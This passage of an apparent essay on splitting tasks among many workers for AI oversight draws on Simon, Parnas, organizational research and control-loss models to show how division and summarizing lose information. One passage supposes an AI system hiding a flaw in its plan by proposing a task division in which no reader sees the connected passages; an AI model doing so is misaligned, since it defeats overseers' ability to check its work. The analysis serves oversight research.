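| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The matrix is nearly decomposable because its large numbers form two blocks, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is small or zero.

Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees and those in room B at 18 and 12, so that the rooms average 25 and 15. After three hours, both cubicles in room A are at about 24.7 degrees and both in room B are at about 15.3. A prediction that ignored room B would have put room A at 25 degrees, which is off by only about 0.3, because in the short run the rooms have almost no effect on each other.

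After 200 hours the rooms are at 20.1 and 19.9 degrees. A forecast for room B that still ignored room A would now be off by almost five degrees, and room A's average temperature is all that is needed to correct it. If both cubicles in room A had started at 25 degrees instead of 30 and 20, the temperature of each cubicle in room B would never have differed by even a hundredth of a degree. In the long run the rooms affect each other only through their averages. Simon points out that once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

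All this depends on heat passing slowly between the rooms. If the rate were 0.5 instead of 0.01, the rooms would even out half as fast as the cubicles do, and there would be no period in which one room had reached an even temperature but the building had not.

### Two watchmakers and a safe

Simon also tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch as a single piece, and if the phone interrupts him, everything he has put together falls apart. Hora first builds groups of ten parts that hold together. He joins ten of these into a larger group, and ten of the larger groups make a watch. He therefore completes 111 small assemblies per watch, and when the phone rings he loses only the one he is working on.

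If the phone rings during one addition in a hundred, Tempus completes 1,000 additions in a row in about 43 of every million attempts, while Hora completes ten in a row in about nine of every ten. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

The exact ratio is about half that. If p is the chance of an interruption, a watchmaker needs on average

((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p

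additions to complete an assembly of n parts, counting the ones he has to repeat. With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions for his 1,000 parts. Hora needs about 10.6 for each assembly and about 1,170 for the watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's figure is higher because he counted only five additions for each of Hora's attempts. That is roughly what Hora loses when an attempt fails, but most of his attempts succeed, and those take ten.

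If the phone never rang, Hora would do slightly more work than Tempus, making 1,110 additions per watch instead of 1,000. By the same formula, Tempus is faster as long as the phone rings less than about once in 5,000 additions.

A worker with fifteen minutes is like a watchmaker whose phone rings every fifteen minutes. Her time is well spent only if what she leaves behind holds together without her. Simon thought that in problem solving, a partial result holds together if people can recognize it as progress toward the goal.

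His example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries the 10^20 combinations blindly needs 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can find each setting in about 50 attempts and open the safe in about 500.

Without the clicks, giving ten burglars one dial each would be useless, because none of them could tell whether her dial was right until all ten were. They could divide up the combinations instead, if each had her own copy of the safe. But even a billion burglars would have to make 50 billion attempts each, which takes about 1,600 years at one attempt per second. The tree of 2^100 workers from the hopeful view would open the safe at once, because it could assign more than ten billion workers to every combination, but nobody could ever run it.

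With the clicks, someone can tell that one part is right while the others are still wrong, which makes splitting the task worthwhile. A proof checker similarly shows whether each step of a formal proof is right, and this is one reason teams of AI agents do well at writing such proofs. The tram plan has no comparable check on each part. The reader of page 40 followed her instructions correctly, but the official still came to the wrong conclusion.

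### Which questions split well

Applied to questions, Simon's idea is that a question splits well when each part of the material affects the rest of the answer only through a short summary. For the hundred-page tram plan, this means that

answer = g(s(page 1), s(page 2), …, s(page 100)),

where s is a short summary that a reader can write from one page, and g is whatever the official does with the summaries. If she wants to know what the whole plan costs, s is the sum of money on the page and g is addition. The readers can forget everything else on their pages, just as someone in room B can forget about the individual cubicles in room A.

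If the official wants to know whether the 100-page plan contradicts itself, short summaries of its pages may not be enough. Any statement could conflict with any other, so a reader who wanted to be safe would have to copy out most of her page. The official could instead give every pair of pages to a separate reader, which takes 4,950 readers. Finding contradictions that appear only when someone reads three pages together takes 161,700 readers, and for ten pages it takes about 17 trillion. Adding readers can therefore make up for the lack of a good summary when a few pages interact, but not when many do.

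Under Simon's "empty world hypothesis", most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all the possible interactions. If that holds for the tram plan, only a few of the 4,950 pairs matter, and an official who knew which ones could manage with a handful of readers.

Some material has no such pairs. An editor who notices a change in a character's voice is responding to hundreds of pages at once, and a reader may likewise need the whole of a film review to recognize irony spread across it.

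Simon noted that nearly decomposable matrices are a vanishingly small share of all possible matrices, yet he found systems with this structure everywhere in nature. His watchmaker parable suggests that this is because systems built from stable parts have time to evolve, while the others mostly don't. That is a reason to expect the structure in things that evolved or that people put together with many interruptions, but a model that writes a hundred-page plan in one run is more like Tempus working without interruptions. The model may still write plans with separable parts, because it learned from plans that people wrote, but Simon's argument gives no assurance that it will.

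Simon also warned that if important systems are complex without having this structure, they may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because analyzing them would take more memory and computation than we have. He didn't claim to know whether people understand the world because it is made of separable groups, or whether it only looks that way because they fail to notice the rest. Similarly, a plan may seem to an overseer to divide neatly into parts only because she can't see how the parts interact.

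An overseer who relies on summaries also can't assume that a small omission will have a small effect. Simon added a chapter on complexity to the 1996 edition of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. *Simon on complexity*, a blog post about that chapter, points out that chaos theory casts doubt on his earlier conclusions. In the building, a detail that the average leaves out soon stops mattering, but in a chaotic system it grows. If an error of a hundredth of a degree doubled every day, it would exceed ten degrees after ten days, and knowing the average temperature of room A would not help to forecast room B. The post suggests that mass protests may work like this, since a broken phone chain or the defection of one leader might decide whether an uprising happens. The post makes clear that this is speculation, and Simon himself discussed chaos in 1996 without giving up near-decomposability.

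### One program, two ways to cut it

Even when a task has a good split, someone has to find it. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed how much the choice of split matters by dividing the same small computer program in two ways. The program makes an index from a list of lines, such as book titles. It moves the first word of each line to the end, repeats this until every word has been first, and then lists all the versions alphabetically. "Tram Depot Costs" also appears as "Depot Costs Tram" and "Costs Tram Depot", so a reader who remembers any one word can find the title.

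Based on small experiments, Parnas thought most programmers would divide this work by steps. One part of the program reads the lines, a second makes the shifted versions, a third sorts them, a fourth prints the result, and a fifth runs the others in order. Parnas called these parts modules, meaning pieces of work that one person or team is responsible for. Every step works on the same tables in the computer's memory, so all the programmers need to know exactly how the tables are laid out.

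In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the others. For instance, one module stores the lines, and the others can use it to get the third letter of the second word in line five, but their programmers don't need to know how or where the letters are stored. He called this information hiding. He then listed five decisions that the programmers might want to change later, and worked out which modules they would have to rewrite.

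| Decision to change | Work divided by steps | Work divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One module | One module |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | One module |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | One module |
| Indexing the shifted lines instead of storing them in full | Three modules | One module |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | At least two modules | One module |

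The finished program could be identical in both cases. The only difference is the size of the interfaces, meaning how much each programmer has to know about the others' work. When the work is divided by steps, the teams must design the tables together before anyone can start. With information hiding, they only have to agree on the names and inputs of some functions.

How well a task can be divided therefore depends on how people divide it, and the obvious way may be a bad one. The official in the tram example divided the plan by pages because it came in pages. If she had made one reader responsible for the northern depot and let him search the whole plan, he would have found page 40 and learned that the manufacturer was paying.

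Parnas argued from an example, without measuring anything. He reported that students had built the program successfully with information hiding, but his claim that it was easier to understand was, in his words, a "subjective judgment." The example was also small, since a good programmer could have written the whole program alone in a week or two. Even at this scale, Parnas found a mistake in his own division. He had specified the order in which one module would supply the shifted lines, although no other module needed to know it, and this ruled out some simpler designs.

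He advised starting with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each one its own module. This is good advice for people who have built similar programs, but others would struggle to write the list.

Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien (2015), in *Object Salience in the Division of Labor*, point out that m workers can share n tasks in m^n ways, so three workers could share the eighteen operations in Adam Smith's account of pin-making in about 387 million ways. Picking the best requires knowing which operations depend on one another and how strongly. Raveendran and colleagues argue that people faced with a new task instead tend to divide it by the objects they can picture. When building a chair, they are more likely to have one person make the legs and another the seat than to have one do all the sawing and another all the sanding. This habit is reasonable for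 chairs but offers less guidance for a task like an economic forecast, which has no physical parts.

### Too many pieces and too few

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, used a computer simulation to study how much performance a company loses when it divides a task in the wrong place. The simulated company has to make 30 yes-or-no decisions, which form five groups of six. Each decision's contribution to performance depends on other decisions in its group and, through a few links, on decisions in a neighboring group. Ethiraj and Levinthal drew the contributions at random between 0 and 1 and averaged them to get the company's score, so a company that decides by coin flips scores about 0.5.

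The managers don't know about the five groups. They divide the 30 decisions equally among teams, anywhere from one team with all 30 to 30 teams with one each. In every period, each team picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it if that would raise the average contribution of its own decisions, regardless of the effect on other teams' decisions. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran the simulation for 100 periods and averaged the results over 100 simulated companies.

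With five teams, which matches the real groups, the score rose to 0.680. A single team reached 0.663. It improved slowly because it could try only one change per period, but it checked every change against the whole company, so it never made things worse. With 30 teams, the score stopped improving after about ten periods and then fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Each team kept improving its own decision, which made other teams' choices worse, so those teams then changed theirs.

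Small mistakes in the number of teams did little harm. Companies with three or six teams did about as well as those with five, and only those with ten or more did significantly worse. A manager who has a rough idea of the structure can therefore get most of the benefit. Having far too many teams was much more harmful than having too few, because a company with far too many never reaches the level at which the five teams leveled off. A company with too few needs more time, but the single team reached 0.685, slightly above that level, when it had 1,000 periods.

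Ethiraj and Levinthal also ran a version in which ten companies worked on the same 30 decisions, and each could replace one of its modules with a better-scoring version copied from another company. When companies only copied, having too many modules was better than having too few, because a company that copies a large module takes on its bad decisions along with the good ones. But when teams also kept making their own changes, having too many modules was harmful again. Companies with five modules reached a score of 0.718, while those with 15 or 30 barely improved on their starting point.

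This bears on the proposal to have many groups of workers try the same subquestion and keep the best answer. That works in the simulation because every module has its own score, like the click in Simon's safe, so a company can see which version is better. But if the pieces are far too small, even choosing the best version of each doesn't help much, because the best version of one may not fit the best version of the next.

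The simulated teams are more shortsighted than real ones. They never warn each other about a change, and no coordinator overrules them. Ethiraj and Levinthal also built the five groups into the model, so it can't show how many real tasks have such groups. But they describe a real case with the same pattern, the design of Intel's Itanium chip. Up to 500 people worked on it in separate groups that didn't know exactly how their pieces would fit together. In 1996 the project's leaders put the pieces side by side for the first time and found that the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Later, when engineers sped up slow signals in one module, they often disrupted the timing in others, and a single change could force several hundred people to revise their work.

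### Do organizations match what they make?

If dividing work along the wrong lines does so much harm, successful organizations should have learned to avoid it. Researchers call this expectation the mirroring hypothesis, which predicts that people whose work is technically connected will also be connected organizationally, for instance by talking often, sharing an office or working for the same company. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies, mostly of software, cars, semiconductors and other manufactured products. About half tested whether organizational connections match technical ones, and the rest looked at whether organizations perform better when they match well.

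Of the 50 studies that looked for a match between the divisions of work and product in companies and industries, 70% found a strong match, 22% a partial one and 8% none. Most companies therefore divide their work roughly where the product divides. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the organizational record, although all of these companies were building products that someone had already described in parts.

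It is harder to say whether the organization's structure or the product's came first. The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that organizations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak tested this idea on pairs of similar products, one from a tightly knit organization and the other from a loosely connected one. In every pair, the loosely connected organization made the more modular product. The chance that a change to one component would spread to others differed between paired products by up to a factor of eight.

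A good match between an organization's structure and its task doesn't prove that the organization has found the task's natural divisions, since it may have imposed its own. This is fine for some products, because a company that needs a modular chip can design one. But an overseer trying to understand an existing plan can't choose how the plan is structured. If a hundred readers each see one page, they will describe the plan as a collection of separate facts, even if its parts depend on one another.

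The studies of performance include ten cases that Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization. In these, companies did badly because they divided their work according to a design that looked modular, then ran into connections they hadn't known about. Chrysler, for example, gave a supplier a written specification for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers. The supplier misunderstood parts of it, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. They succeeded the second time, after their engineers began meeting in person and talking on the phone every day. Ford failed when it tried to hand over whole sections of its cars to suppliers quickly. Hyundai did the same more slowly, working out the connections first, and seemed to be succeeding.

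Companies that assemble complex products from other firms' parts often protect themselves by learning about more than their own share of the work. Colfer and Baldwin, borrowing a phrase from earlier research, say these companies "know more than they make". In 20 of the performance studies, companies had such overlapping knowledge or other ties across the divisions in their work, and all of them did well. Colfer and Baldwin warn that researchers prefer to study successful companies, so there may be failures that nobody wrote about. But the finding matches Byrnes's experience of engineering teams, and it conflicts with the design of factored cognition, which limits each worker's knowledge to her own task.

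The best counterexample is open-source software, which volunteers around the world write together. Of 18 studies that looked for a match in open projects, most of them software projects, ten found none. People who have never spoken to each other change the same piece of code on the same day, because they can see in the code what others have done. That is encouraging for strong HCH, in which workers share a memory. But these volunteers can also see the entire program, run it after each change and undo whatever breaks it. Many projects also rely on a small core of regular contributors who know the whole system, work on all parts of it and talk to each other frequently.

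### Making the cut without understanding the whole

Splitting a task well requires knowing which parts affect which, but not understanding every part. An engineer who decides where to hang the thermometers in Simon's building has to know where the thick walls are, but doesn't have to know the temperature of any cubicle. The simulations suggest that even the boundaries between parts don't have to be exactly right. An overseer could in principle split a plan well without being able to judge most of what is in it.

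Weak connections are hard to identify without knowing the work in detail. Somebody has to understand both page 40 and page 71 to know that they have nothing to do with each other. Colfer and Baldwin write that designers usually get this knowledge by first studying the connections and what causes them. They remove as many as they can by setting fixed rules, and only then let people work separately. This process is long and can't be skipped. Intel learned about its connections more painfully, by assembling the pieces and seeing what went wrong. In both cases somebody could tell whether the whole thing worked, but an overseer who turns to task decomposition because she can't judge the whole has no such test.

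A city official can borrow divisions that other people have already worked out, such as the ways accountants have long split budgets so that errors show up. This should help with tram plans and contracts. It will help least with new kinds of work, where Wentworth thinks people struggle most to find a good split and where an overseer of very capable AI systems may need one most.

She can also ask someone else to choose the division, as Stuhlmüller suggests a worker could, but whoever chooses it needs to know how the parts are connected. The AI system that wrote the plan may know this better than anyone. However, it could hide a flaw by proposing a division in which no reader sees both of the passages that together reveal it. An honest system might propose such a division by accident, just as competent programmers would have divided Parnas's program by steps.

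A more promising way to test a division is to compare it with another. The official could have one group read the plan page by page and a second group read it depot by depot. The first group would report that nobody is paying for the northern depot, and the second would report that the manufacturer is paying for it. Even without understanding the plan, she could see that readers using one of the divisions had missed something. If the groups agreed, she would have some reassurance, though not proof, since both could have missed the same connection.

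Ethiraj and Levinthal advise designers to prefer fewer, larger pieces when in doubt. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to supervise thinking in fifteen-minute steps, because with larger pieces each worker sees more of the plan and does more of her reasoning in her head, where the overseer can't inspect it.

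## What is lost along a reporting chain when everyone shares the goal

Even when an overseer divides a task in the right places, most of the workers' answers in a large tree reach her only as summaries of summaries. In a company, some information is lost because employees slant their reports to suit themselves. But people with no motive to mislead also lose information, and longer chains tend to lose more.

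### Passing a story down a line

Frederic Bartlett, a British psychologist, studied such losses in experiments that he published in 1920 and 1932. He used serial reproduction, in which one person reproduces a passage or drawing and each person after that works only from the previous person's version. In one chain of eighteen people, a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat.

Words were preserved no better. In Bartlett's summary, quoted in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), descriptions turned into their opposites, events changed places and conclusions were reversed. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few reproductions. Participants could still be very satisfied with their work, and thought they had at most left out something unimportant. This is a problem for an overseer because people who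 don't know they have changed a message can't warn the next reader.

*Bartlett revisited* (2014), by the psychologist Henry Roediger and colleagues, compared chains of people with single people who recalled the same material several times. The material was lists of related words that leave out an obvious one. A typical list of this kind contains "bed", "rest" and "dream" but not "sleep", and many people later remember seeing "sleep". When one person recalled a list repeatedly, the number of correct words stayed constant. Along a chain, it fell sharply, while the number of false words held steady, so false words made up a growing share of what people passed on. Presumably a real word is lost once someone drops it, but anyone who reads "bed" and "dream" can think of "sleep" again.

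Some material survives better. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, point out that Bartlett never claimed that remembering is always inaccurate. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* found that people passed "The Vanishing Hitchhiker", a story about a passenger who disappears from a car, along a chain better than the material Bartlett had used, though not perfectly. This fits Bartlett's theory that people rebuild a memory from what they already know. Better recall of familiar material only partly helps an overseer, who most needs to hear about a plan's unusual features. If every coordinator fills gaps with what is normal, a strange plan will gradually come to look ordinary.

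In *Communication and its constraints on the structure of organisations*, Laing (1980) designed an experiment with a chain of command in mind. He sorted spoken information into 21 types and measured what happened to it as it passed through a series of people. Distortions often produced the exact opposite of the intended effect.

Workers in an oversight tree would write to each other, so they could copy a sentence exactly instead of relying on memory. They could also ask what a message meant, if the design allowed it. Tan and Fay (2011), in *Cultural transmission in the laboratory*, found that chains preserved information better when neighbors could interact. But coordinators can't copy everything, because the overseer would then have to read it all. They have to decide what to leave out, and readers can misunderstand even an exact copy.

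### A fraction lost at every level

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Oliver Williamson (1967) used Bartlett's results to explain why companies don't grow without limit. He began from the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that the people at the top of large, authoritarian organizations are likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

A subordinate effectively carries out some fraction *a* of a superior's intentions. If a manager passes on 90% of her instructions correctly and a foreman passes on 95% of what he receives, 85.5% reach the worker. Williamson simplified this by using the same *a* at every level. A company with n levels has n − 1 steps from top to bottom, so the fraction that gets through is a^(n−1). The rest is control loss, the part of what the top intends or needs to know that is lost along the way.

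The span of control, s, is the number of subordinates who report to one superior. With one person at the top, s people below her and s people below each of those, the lowest level has s^(n−1) workers. Only these workers make the product, and each produces the fraction a^(n−1) of what she would produce if she did exactly what the top intended. Output is therefore proportional to

s^(n−1) × a^(n−1) = (as)^(n−1).

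The company still has to pay every worker her full wage. Adding a level multiplies the wage bill by about s but multiplies output by only a times s. If a is 0.9, each new level raises the wage cost per unit of output by about 11%, and at some size that cost exceeds the price of the unit. If a were 1, the wage cost per unit would stay the same and a profitable company could grow without limit.

Suppose that a is 0.9 and that each superior has ten subordinates and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them. Suppose also that a worker who did exactly what the top intended would produce twice her wage after other costs. The company's profit then depends on its size as follows.

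| Steps from top to bottom | Workers at the lowest level | Share of intentions that survives | Profit, in workers' wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 280 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | 1,360 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | 450 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53% | −113,600 |

Williamson wrote that the loss along a reporting chain would exist even if subordinates' objectives were "perfectly consonant" with those of their superiors, and that conflicting objectives would only add to it. One reason he gave is that each new level requires every message to be reproduced once more. The other is that an executive who is already fully occupied can learn about the new parts of her company only by giving up some detail about the old ones. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz later replied that the limit on a firm's size depends on how superiors supervise their workers.

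The model shows what follows if *a* is below 1, but not how far below 1 it is. It also concerns companies, where each worker's output adds to a total. The company with a million workers in the table loses money, but it still makes as much as 531,441 workers who follow the top's intentions perfectly. If labor were free, a shoe manufacturer would still benefit from growing. An overseer usually wants one correct answer, and if that answer depends on the reading about the northern depot, half a million other good readings can't replace it.

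For her purposes, *a* makes more sense as the chance that a fact survives one step. If each coordinator has ten subordinates, a message from one of a million readers takes six steps to reach the top, and with a = 0.9 it arrives intact about 53% of the time. If each coordinator has only two, the message takes 20 steps and arrives 12% of the time. In a tree of 2^100 workers, the size discussed in the hopeful view, a message from the lowest level takes 100 steps and arrives about 0.003% of the time. With a = 0.99 it arrives about 37% of the time, and for 90% of messages to arrive, each step could lose no more than about one in 950.

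Overseers could use fewer levels by giving each coordinator more subordinates. With a span of 100, a million readers are only three steps from the top. But each coordinator then has less time for each report and may garble more of them. By the same arithmetic, a span of 100 does better than a span of ten with a = 0.9 if each coordinator gets more than 81% right. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn note that the trade-off can favor either wider spans or more levels.

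### Do the errors have to compound?

The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected in 1980 that Williamson was wrong about how errors accumulate. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, Marris and Mueller held that errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a step can only spoil what is still correct when it gets there. I think they are right about messages that are either intact or garbled, though proportional growth would be even worse for large organizations. At 10% a step, it would destroy 60% of messages after six steps, compared with 47% in Williamson's model, and all of them after ten.

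Errors in numbers accumulate differently, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose each coordinator passes on a cost figure and adds an independent error, typically one million euros, that is equally likely to raise or lower it. After 100 steps the typical error is ten million euros, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Marris and Mueller's other argument concerned monitoring. They wrote the message at one level as

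X_L = b × X_(L+1) + error,

where X_(L+1) is the message at the level above. They argued that effective monitoring could bring b below 1, and concluded that organizations could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this would require a copy to be more faithful to the original than the original itself.

The equation also suggests a problem when b is below 1. Each step shrinks the errors from earlier steps, which keeps them from building up without limit, but it shrinks the original message just as fast. Suppose X is how much more a depot costs than usual, and each coordinator moves the reported cost a tenth of the way back toward the usual one. After 20 steps only 12% of the difference is left, so a depot that costs twice the usual amount is reported as costing only about 12% more than usual.

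A manager can correct errors in reports by checking them against the depot's own accounts, because she is then relying on the source instead of a copy. In Ought's design, a coordinator can do the same by opening the pointer to page 71, but only if she suspects that something is wrong there and has time to look.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think control loss also gets worse over time. A boss with a slightly wrong picture of the work asks slightly wrong questions, and even an honest worker's answers leave her with a worse picture. They simulated one boss and one completely obedient worker through 100 rounds of decisions. In eight of ten runs, the boss's control collapsed suddenly and never recovered, and the other two collapsed when the simulation ran longer.

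They concluded that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, but their simulation only weakly supports this. In an earlier version, the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions, and the organization did not collapse. It collapsed only after they assumed that bad questions do more than proportional harm, which they found more realistic given the research on memory. An overseer can also start a new tree for each question, though the danger is greater when she uses one round of answers to decide what to ask in the next.

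### Conclusions travel up and evidence stays below

Much of the information lost in an organization is lost because people are doing their jobs properly. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon wrote that "uncertainty absorption" occurs when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. They gave the example of turning extensive questionnaire data into easy-to-read statistical tables.

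The same thing could happen with the tram plan. The reader of page 71 reports 40 million euros for "the depot". Her coordinator, who has seen nothing about a second depot, writes that the depot has funding. The next coordinator combines this with similar reports and writes that the budget covers the buildings. Each conclusion is reasonable, but the official no longer has any reason to ask which depot the money is for.

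March and Simon say that someone who receives such a report is "severely limited in his ability to judge its correctness" (quoted in Hansen and Borch, 2021, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*). He can check whether it is consistent with itself and with other reports, but beyond that he has to rely on his confidence in the source and what he knows about its biases. This is a problem for oversight, where the work was split because the overseer couldn't judge the whole by herself.

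Hansen and Borch found a more extreme case in finance, drawing on 182 interviews, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk. Models turned masses of market data into usable predictions, but even experts couldn't fully explain how some models, particularly neural networks, did this. A trader who doubts a colleague's conclusion can ask to see the reasoning behind it, but with these models there may be no reasoning that anyone can follow.

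People also drop their doubts when they pass something on, even if someone pays them to relay it faithfully. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, ran online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some listened to forecasts of about a minute each, on house prices in an American city and a retailer's revenue, and then recorded voice messages for others. They could earn a bonus if their message changed listeners' beliefs by the same amount as the original. The experiments varied whether a forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and how reliable the speaker sounded.

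Nearly every message included the prediction, but only about a third mentioned its reliability. Switching from a predicted fall to a predicted rise moved beliefs about the prediction by 1.37 standard deviations among people who heard the originals and by 0.88 among people who heard a retelling, a loss of about a third. Switching the forecast's reliability moved beliefs about reliability by 1.18 standard deviations among the first group and 0.12 among the second, a loss of about 90%. Retelling made reliable forecasts seem less reliable and unreliable forecasts seem more reliable, until listeners could hardly tell them apart.

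This was one step between people who had just heard a short recording. If each step lost the same share of the prediction, about 8% would be left after six. Later steps may lose less because the message is already short, but 0.9 for *a* looks optimistic for people speaking freely.

When Graeber and colleagues asked the speakers afterwards, they remembered how reliable the forecasts were and considered reliability as important as the prediction itself. It hadn't come to mind while they were talking. This makes the experiment more relevant to written reports than Bartlett's experiments are, since a worker with the full text in front of her can also fail to think of mentioning a doubt. The experiment also suggests a simple remedy. When a note on the screen reminded speakers to convey both the prediction and its reliability, information about reliability was no longer lost more than the prediction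 was.

An overseer could therefore require workers to state in every report how sure they are and why. If the workers were copies of one model, she would have to write the instruction only once. This requirement would probably have preserved the doubt about which depot page 71 refers to, if that page's reader noticed it. It would not have helped with page 40, whose reader was completely sure of her answer, with good reason.

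Graeber and colleagues also mention the 2002 American intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to a later RAND Corporation study, the summary left out several qualifiers, and people treated the conclusions "increasingly definitively" as the draft moved up the chain of command. This example is harder to interpret than the experiment because intelligence officials may have had other reasons to sound certain.

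### Workers who run out of time

Even if nobody garbled anything, a hierarchy would be limited by how much each person can read. Roy Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) models an office that has to add up a list of numbers. Each clerk takes a fixed time, say a minute, to read one number and add it to her running total, and clerks can also read each other's totals.

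A single clerk needs 1,024 minutes to add up 1,024 numbers. With 64 clerks, each first adds up 16 numbers, which takes 16 minutes. Half of them then add the other half's totals to their own, and they repeat this until one total is left, which takes six more minutes. The whole job takes 22 minutes. With 512 clerks it takes 11, and adding more clerks doesn't shorten it further, because almost all the remaining time is spent combining totals. In Radner's fastest arrangements, no layer of managers waits for reports, since everyone starts by reading raw numbers.

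Addition is unusually easy to divide among clerks, because they can group the numbers in any way and get the same sum. But in the puzzle with the 64 rooms, a worker who wants to know where 40 signs lead has to learn where the first 20 lead before she can ask about the rest, so hiring more people doesn't make the search faster. A tree 100 levels deep, with fifteen minutes per worker, could finish in about a day if everyone could work at once. If every worker has to wait for her first answer before asking her second question, the time doubles with each level, and the tree would never finish in practice.

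In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Luis Garicano (2000) modeled a way of sending much less up the hierarchy. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass on only those they can't solve. Their superiors learn to solve the rarer ones and pass on the rest.

For example, suppose each worker meets one problem an hour, solves nine out of ten and needs six minutes of a manager's time for the tenth. One manager can then support 100 workers. If managers also solve nine out of ten of the problems they receive, only one problem in 100 goes higher. Control loss shrinks because fewer problems are passed up. With a = 0.9 at each step, people would garble only about 1.1% of all problems on the way up, since most never leave the worker who found them.

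Companies do work this way, and an oversight tree could too. But Garicano assumes that workers always know when they have failed to solve a problem, which is reasonable for a mechanic whose engine still won't start. The reader of page 40 saw nothing exceptional and so would have passed nothing on. Someone also has to be responsible for reporting each exception, and when two people read different pages, neither is responsible for a contradiction between the pages.

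### Asking five people instead of one

An obvious remedy for unreliable workers is ensembling, which means giving the same subtask to several workers and combining their answers. If five workers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

The improvement from 90% to 99.1% compounds over many steps. A process that needs 100 correct steps in a row succeeds about 42% of the time with five voters at each step, compared with 0.003% for single workers. With eleven voters it succeeds about 97% of the time. On the six steps between a million readers and the official, five voters raise the success rate from 53% to 95%. Williamson's arithmetic is therefore much less of a problem for a tree in which every question can be asked several times.

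The amount of extra work depends on what the voters share. If all five use the same answers from the level below, the tree takes five times as much work. But then they also share one way of splitting the question, so a mistake in the split affects all five. If each voter splits the question in her own way and gets her own answers, the work multiplies by five at every level, reaching 15,625 times as much after six levels.

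Copies of the same model are unlikely to make mistakes independently. Suppose each worker is still right 90% of the time, but all of them make some of their mistakes together.

| Steps on which all workers make the same mistake | One step, five voters | 100 steps, five voters | 100 steps, any number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 42% | Close to 100% |
| 1% | 98.4% | 19% | At most 37% |
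| 2% | 97.5% | 8% | At most 13% |
| 10% (every mistake) | 90% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

If workers share even a small fraction of their mistakes, there is a limit to how accurate voting can be, however many voters are added. On questions that most workers get wrong, voting lowers accuracy. If each worker is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

People share blind spots too, although they aren't copies of one another. People who study a list with "bed", "rest" and "dream" on it tend to remember "sleep" even if it wasn't there, so a vote among them could confirm the mistake. *How memory biases affect information transmission* starts from Bartlett's suggestion that information passed along a chain of people shifts in the direction of biases inherent in memory. When everyone's errors go in the same direction, they don't cancel out along a chain, and a vote doesn't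 correct them.

An overseer can try to make her voters differ by giving them different instructions, pages or underlying models. She can't easily tell whether she has succeeded, because five voters who agree on the right answer look the same as five who share a mistake. To find out, she would have to test them on questions whose answers she already knows, and hope that they share no other mistakes on the questions she can't check.

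### Which mistakes get through

Majority voting treats all errors alike, but approving a dangerous plan is usually worse than rejecting a good one. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organizations by which of these errors they let through. The reviewers in their model have no conflicts of interest. They are honest but fallible, and tell each other only whether they think a project is good or bad.

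In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the next. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, two reviewers approve it with probability p² in a hierarchy and p(2 − p) in a polyarchy. The table shows the results when each reviewer approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and reviewers make mistakes independently.

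| Who has to approve | Reviewers | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Either of two | 2 | 96% | 36% |
| Both of two | 2 | 64% | 4% |
| At least three of five | 5 | 94% | 6% |
| Both members of any one of three pairs | 6 | 95% | 12% |

With two reviewers, one approval should be enough if a plan they disagree on is still worth the risk on average. If a bad plan could do enormous harm, both should have to approve, even though this rejects a third of the good plans.

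Sah and Stiglitz also showed that mixed structures can get as close to perfect as anyone likes. Replacing each reviewer in the last row's three pairs with a whole group of six gives 36 people, who approve 99.9% of good plans and 4% of bad ones. Doing the same again gives 216 people, who approve practically every good plan and 0.5% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that only the cost of decisions prevents perfect decisions, as long as reviewers do better than chance.

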